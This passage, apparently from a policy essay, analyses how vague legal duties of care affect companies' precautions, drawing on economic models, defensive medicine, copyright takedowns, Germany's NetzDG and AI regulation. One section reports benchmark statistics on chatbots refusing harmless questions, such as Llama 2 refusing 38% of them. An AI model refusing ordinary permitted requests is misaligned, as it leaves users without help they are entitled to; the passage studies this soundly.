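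The nonprofits quote an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of roughly a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Even a court that accepted the figure could not use it directly in Hand's formula, which requires an estimate of how much a particular precaution would lower that chance. If the precaution is a court-ordered halt, the judge would have to estimate how much danger would remain if five companies stopped and others continued, then weigh the reduction in danger against the loss of everything the five would otherwise have built.

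## How uncertainty about a duty changes the care a company takes

A developer under a duty of reasonable care has to choose its precautions before any court decides how much care is enough. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty can lead a company to take too much care or too little. Their result holds even for a "risk-neutral" company, one that cares only about its average profit.

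### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Let *x* be the care a company takes, *c*(*x*) the cost of that care, and *D*(*x*) the damages the company can expect to pay if a court finds the care insufficient. *D* allows for the chance of an accident, so it falls as care rises. Suppose that *D* equals the expected harm to everyone else. The socially best level of care, *x*\*, then minimises *c*(*x*) + *D*(*x*). At that level, *c*′(*x*\*) = |*D*′(*x*\*)|, as under Hand's formula, where the prime marks a rate of change per unit of care.

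The company does not know what level the court will require. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that the court accepts *x* as sufficient. The company then minimises

*c*(*x*) + [1 − *F*(*x*)]*D*(*x*).

One more unit of care changes this sum by *c*′(*x*) − [1 − *F*(*x*)]|*D*′(*x*)| − *f*(*x*)*D*(*x*). Here *f*, the density of *F*, is the increase in the chance of acceptance that the extra unit buys. At *x*\*, *c*′ equals |*D*′|, and the expression shrinks to *F*(*x*\*)|*D*′(*x*\*)| − *f*(*x*\*)*D*(*x*\*). If this is negative, going beyond *x*\* saves the company money. It therefore over-complies when

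*f*(*x*\*)*D*(*x*\*) > *F*(*x*\*)|*D*′(*x*\*)|.

The left-hand side is the reward for escaping liability. Extra care raises the chance of acceptance by *f*, and if the court accepts the company's care, the company avoids the whole bill *D*, including the cost of accidents that would have happened however careful it was. The right-hand side is the incentive that uncertainty removes. Extra care cuts expected harm by |*D*′|, but with probability *F* the company would have paid nothing anyway, so it gains nothing from the cut.

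### A worked example

Suppose each unit of care costs 1, and with *x* units of care an accident costing 100 happens with probability 1/(1 + *x*). Then *c* = *x* and *D* = 100/(1 + *x*), and the best level of care, which minimizes *c* + *D*, is 9. If the law plainly requires 9, the company takes exactly 9, because less would expose it to the full damages and more would save it nothing.

Now suppose the company thinks the required level follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 9. The standard deviation measures how unsure the company is. With a standard deviation of 2, it thinks there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the court will require a level between 7 and 11.

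| Standard deviation | Care the company takes | Chance that a court accepts it | Company's expected cost | Cost of care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known duty) | 9.0 | 100% | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 10.6 | 95% | 11.1 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 86% | 12.3 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 67% | 13.6 | 19.3 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 50% | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 8.1 | 47% | 13.9 | 19.1 |

A company over-complies when it is slightly uncertain about the duty and takes too little care when it is very uncertain, even though the court is always as likely to require too much care as too little. At a standard deviation of 2, one more unit of care at *x*\* greatly improves the chance of acceptance, so *fD* is about 2.0, well above *F*|*D*′| at 0.5. At a standard deviation of 12, the same unit barely changes that chance, and *fD* falls to 0.33, below *F*|*D*′|. The two effects cancel at a standard deviation of about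 8.

Over-compliance raises the company's own expected cost by more than a third, from 9.0 to 12.3, but raises the total cost to society (last column) by only 2%. The social cost rises so little because extra care near the best level prevents almost as much harm as it costs. The waste would be larger if the company could respond only in big steps, such as withholding a useful product.

For AI, how wide the uncertainty is therefore matters as much as whether it exists. If estimates of a precaution's worth differ a hundredfold, as they may for rare AI accidents, the duty resembles the case with a standard deviation of 12, where the model predicts too little care. But Calfee and Craswell find that a risk-averse company leans further towards over-compliance. This fits the usual account of defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to avoid lawsuits.

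Lawmakers could in principle correct either error by announcing a different level of required care. To get a care level of 9 in the example, they would have to make companies expect a requirement of about 6.5 if the standard deviation is 2, or about 16 if it is 12. But they would need to know how uncertain companies are, and Calfee and Craswell concede that little is known about how changing the official wording affects what people expect courts to do.

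### What the company has to pay if it loses

So far the company has paid full damages whenever its care fell short, but in practice it may escape detection. With a standard deviation of 2 and a 50% chance that an accident is traced to it, the company takes 9.8 units of care instead of 11.2. At 40% it takes 9.0, and at 25% it takes 4.1. An AI catastrophe would be hard to miss, but investigators might not be able to tell whose model was involved. Smaller failures that could warn of a catastrophe are easier to hide.

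The textbook remedy is to divide damages by the chance of punishment, so that a company with a 50% chance of paying would pay double. Calfee and Craswell show that this sets damages too high when some of the uncertainty comes from the duty itself. In the example, a company that takes 9 units of care has a 50% chance of losing in court even if detection is certain, but doubling its damages would make the over-compliance worse. The damages multiplier that leads the company to take 9 units of care is about 0.4 when the standard deviation is 2 and about 1.2 when it is 12.

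When a fine is fixed regardless of harm, reducing the danger lowers the company's expected fine only if it also improves the chance that its care is accepted. With a standard deviation of 2, a fixed fine below about 13 leads the company to take no care and pay the fine. A fine of 20 produces 12.3 units of care, and a fine of 100 produces 13.9. With a standard deviation of 12, however, the company takes no care when the fine is 20, because each unit of care costs more than it saves in expected fines. The per-violation penalties that California seeks from OpenAI are partly of this fixed kind.

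Courts may also limit damages to harm that proper care would have prevented. A company that falls slightly short then owes only slightly more than one that complies, so meeting the standard no longer saves it a large sum. Uncertainty therefore stops encouraging over-compliance and only weakens the incentive to take care. In the example, the company takes 7.7 units of care at a standard deviation of 2 and 6.6 at 12. It is uncertain how often courts apply this limit. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, observe that courts often award full damages when they cannot tell whether an accident would have happened anyway. Courts would frequently be unable to tell after an AI disaster, for example if an attacker could have obtained similar help from a rival's model.

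### A catastrophe larger than the developer's assets

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The utility can lose at most its hundred million, so it may invest too little in safety or build a plant that it should not build.

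Shavell finds that when a company's assets are less than the harm it could cause, a duty of care is better than strict liability at keeping it careful. Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident it causes, however careful it was. If the company in the example has assets of 30 and could cause an accident costing 100, it takes about 4.5 units of care under strict liability. Under a known duty to take 9 units, it takes all 9, because complying frees it from any liability. It keeps complying until its assets fall to 25, a quarter of the harm.

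Vagueness removes much of that advantage. With the same assets of 30 and a standard deviation of 2, the company takes about 4.8 units of care, barely more than under strict liability. The same mild uncertainty that led a company able to pay in full to over-comply now causes a serious shortfall in care. Imperfect detection reduces the incentive further. A developer that could pay for half the harm, and has a 50% chance of escaping blame, behaves as if it were liable for only a quarter of the harm.

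Limiting damages to preventable harm can similarly reduce care, even when the duty is clear. If a court could tell whether carelessness had caused each accident, and awarded damages only when it had, the company with assets of 30 would ignore the known duty and take about 4.5 units of care. Stremitzer and Tabbach prefer proportional liability, under which a careless company pays a share of the harm in every accident, equal to the probability that its carelessness was the cause. For example, if carelessness raises the risk of an accident from 10% to 12.5%, it causes one accident in five. The company then pays 20 of the 100 in harm after each accident, which it can afford. If it instead owed the full 100 after one accident in five, it could pay only 30. The proportional rule restores its care to 9 units.

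A fine for poor care has the advantage that a regulator can impose it before any accident, while the company is still solvent. The developer with assets of 30 could pay the fine of 20 that leads to 12.3 units of care. But that level of care again depends on the developer having a fairly good idea of what the regulator requires.

None of these designs helps much against the largest disasters. In the example, when a catastrophe would cause damage worth fifty times the company's assets, the company takes care of about 0.4 whether the duty is known or vague. Proper care would cost 9 and the company owns only 2, so no fine it could pay would make compliance worthwhile. A lawmaker would have to find more money to put at risk, or rely on orders and prohibitions that officials can enforce before the disaster. The problem is smaller at SB 1047's threshold for cyberattack damage, which a large developer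 might well be able to pay.

A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause will not necessarily insure against it. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral company of this kind declines to buy liability insurance because part of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid itself. A risk-averse company buys it only if its assets are large enough. Once insured, a company takes proper care if the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly, but otherwise the policy may weaken its incentive to take care. Installed safety devices are easier to check than the quality of staff training, and a developer's testing practices have elements of both. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurers are adding exclusions as AI-related losses grow.

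A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company could pay. The additional money at risk would mostly belong to other companies, so the responsible developer would take more care only if its rivals could monitor and pressure it. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* instead suggests charging extra damages in cases where companies can pay, to account for disasters where they could not. This could restore the missing incentive to take care. But, as with the textbook multiplier, adding extra damages to a mildly uncertain duty would also encourage over-compliance with respect to ordinary accidents, unless courts could limit them to conduct that contributes to catastrophic risk.

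### Uncertainty about the duty and uncertainty about enforcement

Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, ask whether uncertainty makes a company better or worse off, which is a separate question from how much care it takes. In the basic model, it can do either. In the table above, for example, the company's expected cost rises to 14.0 and then falls to 13.9. They show that the effect becomes definite if enforcement is "targeted", meaning officials are more likely to pursue a company the further it falls short.

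Suppose a company takes 8 units of care. If the law certainly requires 10, the shortfall is 2. If the law is equally likely to require 6 or 14, the average requirement is still 10, but the shortfall is either zero or 6, which averages 3. The company gains nothing from exceeding the lenient requirement, but it falls further short of the strict one. This reasoning applies whether the chance of enforcement or the size of the penalty grows with the shortfall. The first case is realistic because a regulator with few staff will probably target the worst AI developers.

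Unlike uncertainty about the duty, uncertainty about detection or the size of penalties doesn't change how much care a risk-neutral company takes, provided the averages stay the same. For example, the expected cost is the same whether a company faces ten certain inspections or an even chance of five or fifteen. Baker and Raskolnikov conclude that a government that wants to keep companies guessing should be vaguer about inspections and penalties than about the duty. For AI law, this would mean publishing what counts as adequate testing while keeping the inspection schedule secret.

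Their result reverses if a company needs advance permission from a regulator cautious enough to approve only applications that comfortably exceed the requirement. A developer offering 8 units of care cannot get approval if the requirement is known to be 10, but it might if the requirement could be 6. Under a licensing scheme for AI models, applicants might therefore be the ones who want the wording kept vague.

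### Compliance when nobody knows the best level

All comparisons with *x*\* assume that someone could identify it. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objects that nobody can identify it for many laws. For instance, American tax law penalised companies that moved abroad without "substantial business activities" in their new country, but there is no economic theory of how much activity is ideal. The authorities took ten years and three attempts to interpret the phrase, moving from a list of factors with a safe harbour to the factors alone, and then to a threshold of 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income.

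Raskolnikov therefore measures compliance by the chance, *F*(*x*), that a company's position would survive official review. The company chooses *x* to maximise *bF*(*x*) − *C*(*x*), where *b* is a benefit it keeps only if the authorities accept its position, and *C* is the cost of strengthening that position. In his simulations, including a rerun of Calfee and Craswell's, greater certainty generally raises the chance of acceptance. In the worked example, too, this chance falls steadily from 100% to 47% as the standard deviation grows from 0 to 12, even though care first rises. A company can therefore take more care under a vague duty and still be more likely to breach it.

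The measure suits frontier AI, where nobody can calculate the best amount of testing, but it doesn't account for whether the testing does any good. If reviewers mainly read documents, a developer could raise its chance of acceptance by improving only its paperwork.

Raskolnikov also expects legal advice to erode compliance over time. Lawyers tend to settle on a shared reading of a vague phrase even without official guidance, and their clients press them to accept cheaper precautions as sufficient. A regulator can respond by clarifying the duty or by reminding everyone that it remains uncertain. The argument is based on how tax practice works, and the effect has not been measured. Still, a few law firms advising a few AI developers could agree on a reading quickly.

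He argues that penalty multipliers should offset only the chance of escaping detection. If they also offset legal uncertainty, a company with a 95% chance of being in the right would face a twentyfold penalty if it lost. The law would then work almost as a ban on conduct that lawmakers had chosen not to ban.

### Companies with different costs

The worked example has one company and one best level of care. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that when companies differ, uncertainty can improve on a clear duty that treats them all alike. Suppose that care costs one company 0.5 per unit and a second company 2, so that their best levels are 13.1 and 6.1. Under a known duty of 9, both take 9, which is too little for the first and too much for the second. If the duty is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 12, they take 11.8 and 5.4, and the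 combined cost of care and harm falls from 42.5 to 40.1, close to the minimum of 39.9. The company for which care costs 1 does slightly worse than under the known duty, taking 8.1 instead of 9.

This is the "smoothing" effect. Companies no longer bunch at the line where liability suddenly stops, because they don't know where it is. A second effect, "projection", arises because companies judge what is reasonable partly from their own circumstances. A company that finds precautions cheap will guess that they are cheap for others too, and so expect a stricter duty. In the simulations in Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's 2024 draft, a little uncertainty raised total costs, a moderate amount brought them almost to the ideal, and a great deal raised them again. The benefit therefore depends on how much companies differ and how uncertain they are, and lawmakers cannot set that uncertainty precisely. Projection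 is probably weak among frontier developers, because they can learn which precautions are common from each other's published safety frameworks.

A regulator can also use an open-ended duty to learn companies' private compliance costs. In the model in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014), companies act first, and the regulator then infers their costs from what they did and sets one requirement for everyone. This can work well when there are many small companies, because none can affect the requirement alone. Some will guess the requirement wrongly and have to pay for changes, but setting a better-informed requirement may be worth that expense.

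A large company has a reason to hide its costs by doing little. Suppose a safeguard would bring the public a benefit of 10 and cost a developer 6 if built in from the start, but 11 if added later. A precise rule issued at the outset would get the safeguard built in. Under a vague duty, the developer can leave it out, knowing that a regulator who weighs costs and benefits will not order it added later at a cost of 11 for a benefit of 10. Frontier developers are large enough to try this, which strengthens the case for early rules on precautions that are expensive to add later, such as those built into training. Test environments and monitoring are easier to change, so a regulator loses less by waiting to see what developers do.

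Evidence from the European Union suggests that large developers see an advantage in vagueness. *Regulating emerging technologies*, a study of how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted, found that smaller firms preferred legal certainty while larger and more influential developers often preferred uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov's account of targeted enforcement suggests that large firms would want clarity too. They cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in which three-quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on tax planning. The European study's explanation is that nobody knows the relevant facts about a new technology, but officials treat the leading developers as experts and so give them some control over what is accepted as fact. Tax authorities rely much less on companies for expertise about taxation.

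## Evidence on what organisations do under vague duties

In Calfee and Craswell's model, a vague duty can produce too much care or too little, so only observation can show which happens in practice. The best measurements of excess caution come from studies of American doctors and of companies that host other people's posts online. Both groups make many similar decisions, which researchers can count.

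### Doctors and malpractice suits

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied all elderly patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme, treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Many states changed their malpractice law in this period. Reforms that directly reduced what doctors and hospitals might have to pay, such as caps on damages, cut spending on these patients by 5 to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications. This suggests that some of the earlier treatment had been over-compliance.

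A US military rule later allowed a cleaner comparison. Active-duty personnel could not sue over their treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families and military retirees could, and so could any patient treated at a civilian hospital under contract. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared the care that active-duty patients received on and off base. Because military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, they subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in either place. Suppose, with invented figures, that active-duty patients cost 900 on base and 1,000 off it, while other patients cost 950 and 1,000. The effect of immunity is (900 − 1,000) − (950 − 1,000) = −50, or about 5%.

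The real figure was also about 5%, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. The researchers got a similar result with a second method, which looked at patients who gained the right to sue when base hospitals closed. Patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, and their health was no worse by any measure the researchers tried. Frakes and Gruber call the spending result "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than others to be on a salary, and active-duty patients are healthier than the general population, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

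Other researchers doubt the earlier result. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman (2017) examined nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005. Hospital spending on Medicare patients did not change significantly, and spending on doctors' services rose by about 4%. They also re-examined the caps of the 1980s and found no fall in spending. The military evidence is therefore the better support for a modest effect in hospitals, concentrated in diagnosis.

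Neither the state reforms nor the military rule changed the wording of the doctor's duty. A cap on damages makes losing a suit less expensive but leaves "reasonable care" as vague as before, while immunity removes the threat of a suit. The studies therefore measure the effect of liability under a vague duty, and doctors might have ordered just as many tests under a clearer duty with the same penalties. Long and hostile disputes are also part of the penalty. Kessler and McClellan (2002), in *How Liability Law Affects Medical Productivity*, found that reforms which make disputes shorter and less hostile also reduce defensive practice substantially.

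One-sided incentives probably matter as well. A doctor may be sued for missing a tumour but seldom for ordering a needless scan, which an insurer usually pays for. An AI developer, by contrast, pays for its own pre-release tests and loses revenue during the delay. Its position is closer to the doctor's when its chatbot refuses a harmless question, because the user bears most of the loss.

### Hosts that remove lawful material

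Copyright law gives online hosts a similar reason for caution. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host avoids damages for a user's infringement if it promptly removes the material after receiving a proper notice. A host without that protection may owe up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Hosts are generally not liable to users for removing lawful material in good faith.

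Several researchers have tested hosts by sending them unfounded complaints. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) describes a 2004 test by the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom. The group posted a famous nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, through ten internet providers and complained that it infringed copyright, and seven of them removed it. Researchers at Oxford tried the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider took it down without question, but an American one first asked the complainant to make the formal declarations that US law requires, including one under penalty of perjury.

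Two providers are too few to show that the perjury declaration made the difference. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, also on the Stanford list. They let creators challenge a removal before an independent body by paying a deposit, which the platform had to cover if the challenge succeeded. Platforms made significantly more correct decisions once wrongful removals cost them money, which suggests that one-sided liability was a cause of the original errors.

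Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) carried out the largest audit, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's web search, and had law students review it by hand. Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity, and in one case in 25 the material complained about was not the copyrighted work. Google was acting on 97.5% of requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. If that rate held in the sample, Google honoured questionable requests that made up at least a quarter of the sample.

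That is an upper limit on wrongful removal, because "questionable" includes requests that merely described the work badly or pointed to a website that had closed. Google helped fund the research, though the researchers say the company did not influence it. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright Owners!* objects that a sample dominated by notices to Google cannot represent takedown requests in general. Most of the hosts that Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed still received few notices and had people check them. Stanford also lists a study of requests against Israeli sites, in which at least 88% of the genuine copyright complaints identified clear infringement.

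Vagueness is a weak explanation for over-removal under the American copyright system. Whether a use of someone's work is "fair" can be very uncertain, but the host does not have to decide. A safe harbour protects it from liability if it follows fairly precise steps, and the simplest way to keep that protection is to remove any material listed in a notice. A safe harbour for AI developers could produce the same behaviour if its steps included withdrawing a feature after any complaint.

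### Germany's deadline for deleting illegal posts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. It required large social networks to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week. The offences were already in the criminal code. Echikson and Knodt (2018), in *Germany's NetzDG*, note that fines for systematic failure could reach €50 million, that the government had not clearly defined either systematic failure or "obviously illegal" content, and that networks faced no penalty for deleting lawful posts. Critics expected networks to delete almost anything that drew a complaint.

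In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21.2% of what users reported under Germany's NetzDG, and Twitter removed 10.8%. Tests also found that networks left up material that should have come down. Liesching, Funke and colleagues (2021) describe one in *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*. A monitoring company working for the German government reported 1,028 posts that it considered clearly illegal in the first half of 2019, and the networks removed 19% of them. Liesching, Funke and colleagues criticise the company for explaining its methods poorly. In February 2020 the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, reported illegal videos to YouTube, which blocked or deleted only 35% of them. YouTube blocked some videos but left up others with identical content.

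A network can have a low removal rate and still remove too many lawful posts. Suppose users complain about 1,000 posts, of which 50 are illegal, and the network removes 200. It has rejected four-fifths of the complaints but deleted at least 150 lawful posts. Detecting over-removal requires checking whether the removed posts were legal, which the German government's official evaluation of the law did not do. Liesching and colleagues found more signs of over-removal than signs against it but considered the data inadequate.

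One sign they cited was YouTube's answer to a questionnaire. The company said that it had removed over 92% of the deleted items within 24 hours in late 2019. It added that it preferred to act quickly, even in doubtful cases, to avoid possible fines, so fast removal did not mean that an item was obviously illegal. This is unusually direct evidence of a motive. However, the questionnaire also asked about planned changes to the law, and YouTube had an interest in looser deadlines.

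*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, did check whether the comments that disappeared were legal. The think tank tracked nearly 1.3 million comments on large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in three countries during two weeks of 2023, and lawyers classified the 43,497 that disappeared. The last column of the table below combines the study's two measures.

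| Site and country | Comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were lawful | Lawful comments deleted per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 5.8 |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11.0 |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.4 |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113 |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63 |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | 39 |

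The think tank suggests that NetzDG's fines may explain the high German shares in the third column. The last column gives that explanation less support. German Facebook pages lost about half as many lawful comments as French ones, while German YouTube channels lost nearly twice as many, although NetzDG applied to both companies. The researchers also could not tell whether the network, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (Mchangama, 2024), by the think tank's director, lists other possible causes, including the networks' own policies and their concern for their reputations.

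The big networks' own content rules make the effect of Germany's NetzDG hard to isolate. Tworek and Leerssen (2019), in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*, explain that the networks first checked a reported post against their own rules and considered German law only if the post passed. Most removals after NetzDG complaints therefore appear to have rested on company rules, which forbid much that is lawful. A network could also reduce its legal exposure by writing those rules broadly.

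Any assessment of over-compliance must include what the deletions achieved. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compared users who had posted the most offensive tweets before the law with other users. The offensiveness of the first group's tweets about refugees, as scored by software, fell by 19%. Hate crimes against refugees fell by 1% more for each standard deviation increase in a municipality's share of followers of the far-right AfD party on Facebook. The number of people using the affected networks rose by 8.1%, so stricter moderation did not drive users away overall. The researchers did not measure the value of the lawful speech that disappeared.

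NetzDG introduced vague terms, a large fine, a short deadline and one-sided liability together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. The size of the maximum fine evidently did not determine those results. Between 2018 and 2020 the authorities fined no network for failing to delete posts, and a company that expects no fine has little reason to over-comply.

### Procedures as proof of care

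Facebook's response to another part of NetzDG came close to gaming. The law required a complaints procedure that was "easily recognisable" and "directly accessible". YouTube and Twitter built it into the reporting link beside each post. Facebook put its form on a separate page that took several clicks to reach, and received less than a hundredth as many complaints as either rival, Tworek and Leerssen report. In 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million, saying that its published figures omitted complaints made through its ordinary reporting system.

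Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that American law encourages this kind of response. Federal sentencing guidelines reduce a company's criminal fine if the company had an "effective" compliance programme, meaning one "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced". Failure to prevent the crime does not in itself make the programme ineffective. A court can see a code of conduct, a training course and a telephone line for complaints, but can't easily tell whether they changed anyone's behaviour. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore copy the visible parts of a good programme and continue the misconduct. Its managers may do the same if they gain from the misconduct while the shareholders pay for it.

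Krawiec points out that a company with fewer compliance procedures than its competitors risks harsher treatment when something goes wrong, so even an honest company with a sound record has to buy more of them. Paper compliance by some companies can therefore cause over-compliance by others. Lawyers and consultants, who help define what an effective programme contains, benefit from the extra demand.

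Krawiec bases the argument on earlier studies, in which she finds little evidence that internal programmes deter misconduct. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how such procedures spread and how courts treat them. US civil rights law forbids employers to discriminate but originally gave them little guidance on how to comply. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, Edelman found that many had responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed attention to the law but did not necessarily change who was hired or promoted.

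Edelman and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated the existence of structures such as grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked. They did so most often when the worker suing had little influence and when the case depended on something a judge could not observe directly. Employers had thus helped to define their own duty. Hand refused to let the tug owners do this in *The T.J. Hooper*, but he was judging a missing radio, which is much easier to assess than a grievance procedure. The study measures judicial deference but not the harm it caused, because the opinions do not show how many of the employers had in fact discriminated.

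Some procedures do change results. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a committee or staff member responsible for the goal worked better, and training had more effect where someone was responsible.

Lori Bennear (2007) studied American states that required factories to write plans for reducing toxic pollution but did not require them to carry the plans out. Reported releases fell by roughly 30% compared with factories elsewhere, though the effect faded after about six years. The factories reported their own releases, so some of the fall may reflect changes in reporting rather than in pollution. Still, the result is some evidence that a duty to plan can reduce pollution by itself. Factories could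 often save money by wasting fewer chemicals, and having to write a plan made them look for those savings. AI developers may find fewer precautions that pay for themselves.

### AI audits, withheld products and refusals

New York City's law on automated hiring tools is an early test of how companies respond to an AI duty with vague scope. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use such tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law or had concluded that it did not apply to them.

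Enforcement was weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. The fine for a first violation is at most $500. The economic model predicts too little care when scope is uncertain, fines are small and detection is unlikely, as was the case here.

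Frontier developers' risk documents are harder to judge. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025 and found that the policies shared many elements, such as capability thresholds and plans for protecting model weights. The companies may have copied a template or agreed on good practice, and we can't tell which by comparing the texts. A better test would be whether an assessment ever changed a decision, for example by delaying a release, but outsiders rarely see the records needed to check.

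Claims about withheld products usually come from the companies themselves. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence features from the European Union because of "regulatory uncertainties" under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. The same update added support for French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation may account for part of the delay. In September 2025 Apple blamed the act for delaying its Live Translation feature for AirPods, while asking the EU to repeal it.

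Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was "unpredictable". The dispute chiefly concerned data protection. Meta had paused plans to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator asked it to. In December 2024 Europe's data protection authorities published an opinion on how the law applies to AI models, and Meta went ahead with the training in May 2025. These events fit the view that uncertainty caused the pause, but the regulator's request would explain them equally well. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, after the opinion, the licence still denied European companies the right to use the multimodal versions.

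The release dates and licence terms show what the companies did, but the reasons come from company statements, often made while lobbying, which can be poor guides to conduct. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. The Apple and Meta disputes also arose under competition and data protection law, so a duty to prevent dangerous behaviour by AI models might affect releases differently.

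Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation came into force, about a third of apps disappeared and the arrival of new ones fell by half. The regulation contains many open-ended duties, but it also brought new costs and large fines, so the study cannot show how much of the decline was due to vagueness. Some of the lost apps may have misused personal data, so their disappearance was not necessarily over-compliance.

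Chatbots' refusals are easier to measure than withheld products. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model, refused 38% of the questions outright with Meta's recommended standing instructions and 14% without those instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused far fewer. The same American law applied in every test, so the differences came from the developers' design choices.

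OR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Justin Cui and colleagues, tested 32 models on a much larger set of harmless prompts. Models that rejected more toxic requests generally rejected more harmless ones too. Some needless refusals may therefore be worth accepting in order to block dangerous requests. Developers have a commercial reason to reduce needless refusals, because a user who gets one can put the same question to a rival's chatbot within seconds. Doctors mostly lack such a reason to order fewer scans.

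## Lists of harms kept by legislatures, regulators and outside bodies

Lawmakers can remove one source of uncertainty about a safety duty by naming the harms it covers. A company then knows what it is supposed to guard against, though it may still not know how much care is enough. How much certainty the list provides depends on how each entry is worded, who can add new ones, and whether it ends with a general clause such as "or any other serious harm".

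A general clause at the end of a list often covers less than it seems to. A 1919 US statute on stolen vehicles listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, then added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". A jury convicted William McBoyle under it for transporting a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), Justice Holmes held that the statute did not apply, although Congress knew in 1919 that aeroplanes existed. Every vehicle on the list ran on land, and he thought people deserved fair warning in words they would commonly understand. Lawyers call this reading *ejusdem generis*, "of the same kind". Drafters usually add a general clause to cover novel harms, but this reading makes it weakest against harms that are truly novel.

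Lists also differ in what is required to add a harm. A legislature can add one simply because voters worry about it. A minister or regulator usually has to meet a statutory test, which may require strong evidence or almost none.

### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia's Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 25 November 2026, after the Labor government made a deal with the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The Act takes effect in 2027 and covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots. It requires online services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", according to *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (Information Age, 2026). The September draft used the British formula "so far as is reasonably practicable" (Australian Government, 2026, *Online Safety Amendment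 (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*), and both versions leave open how much care services must take.

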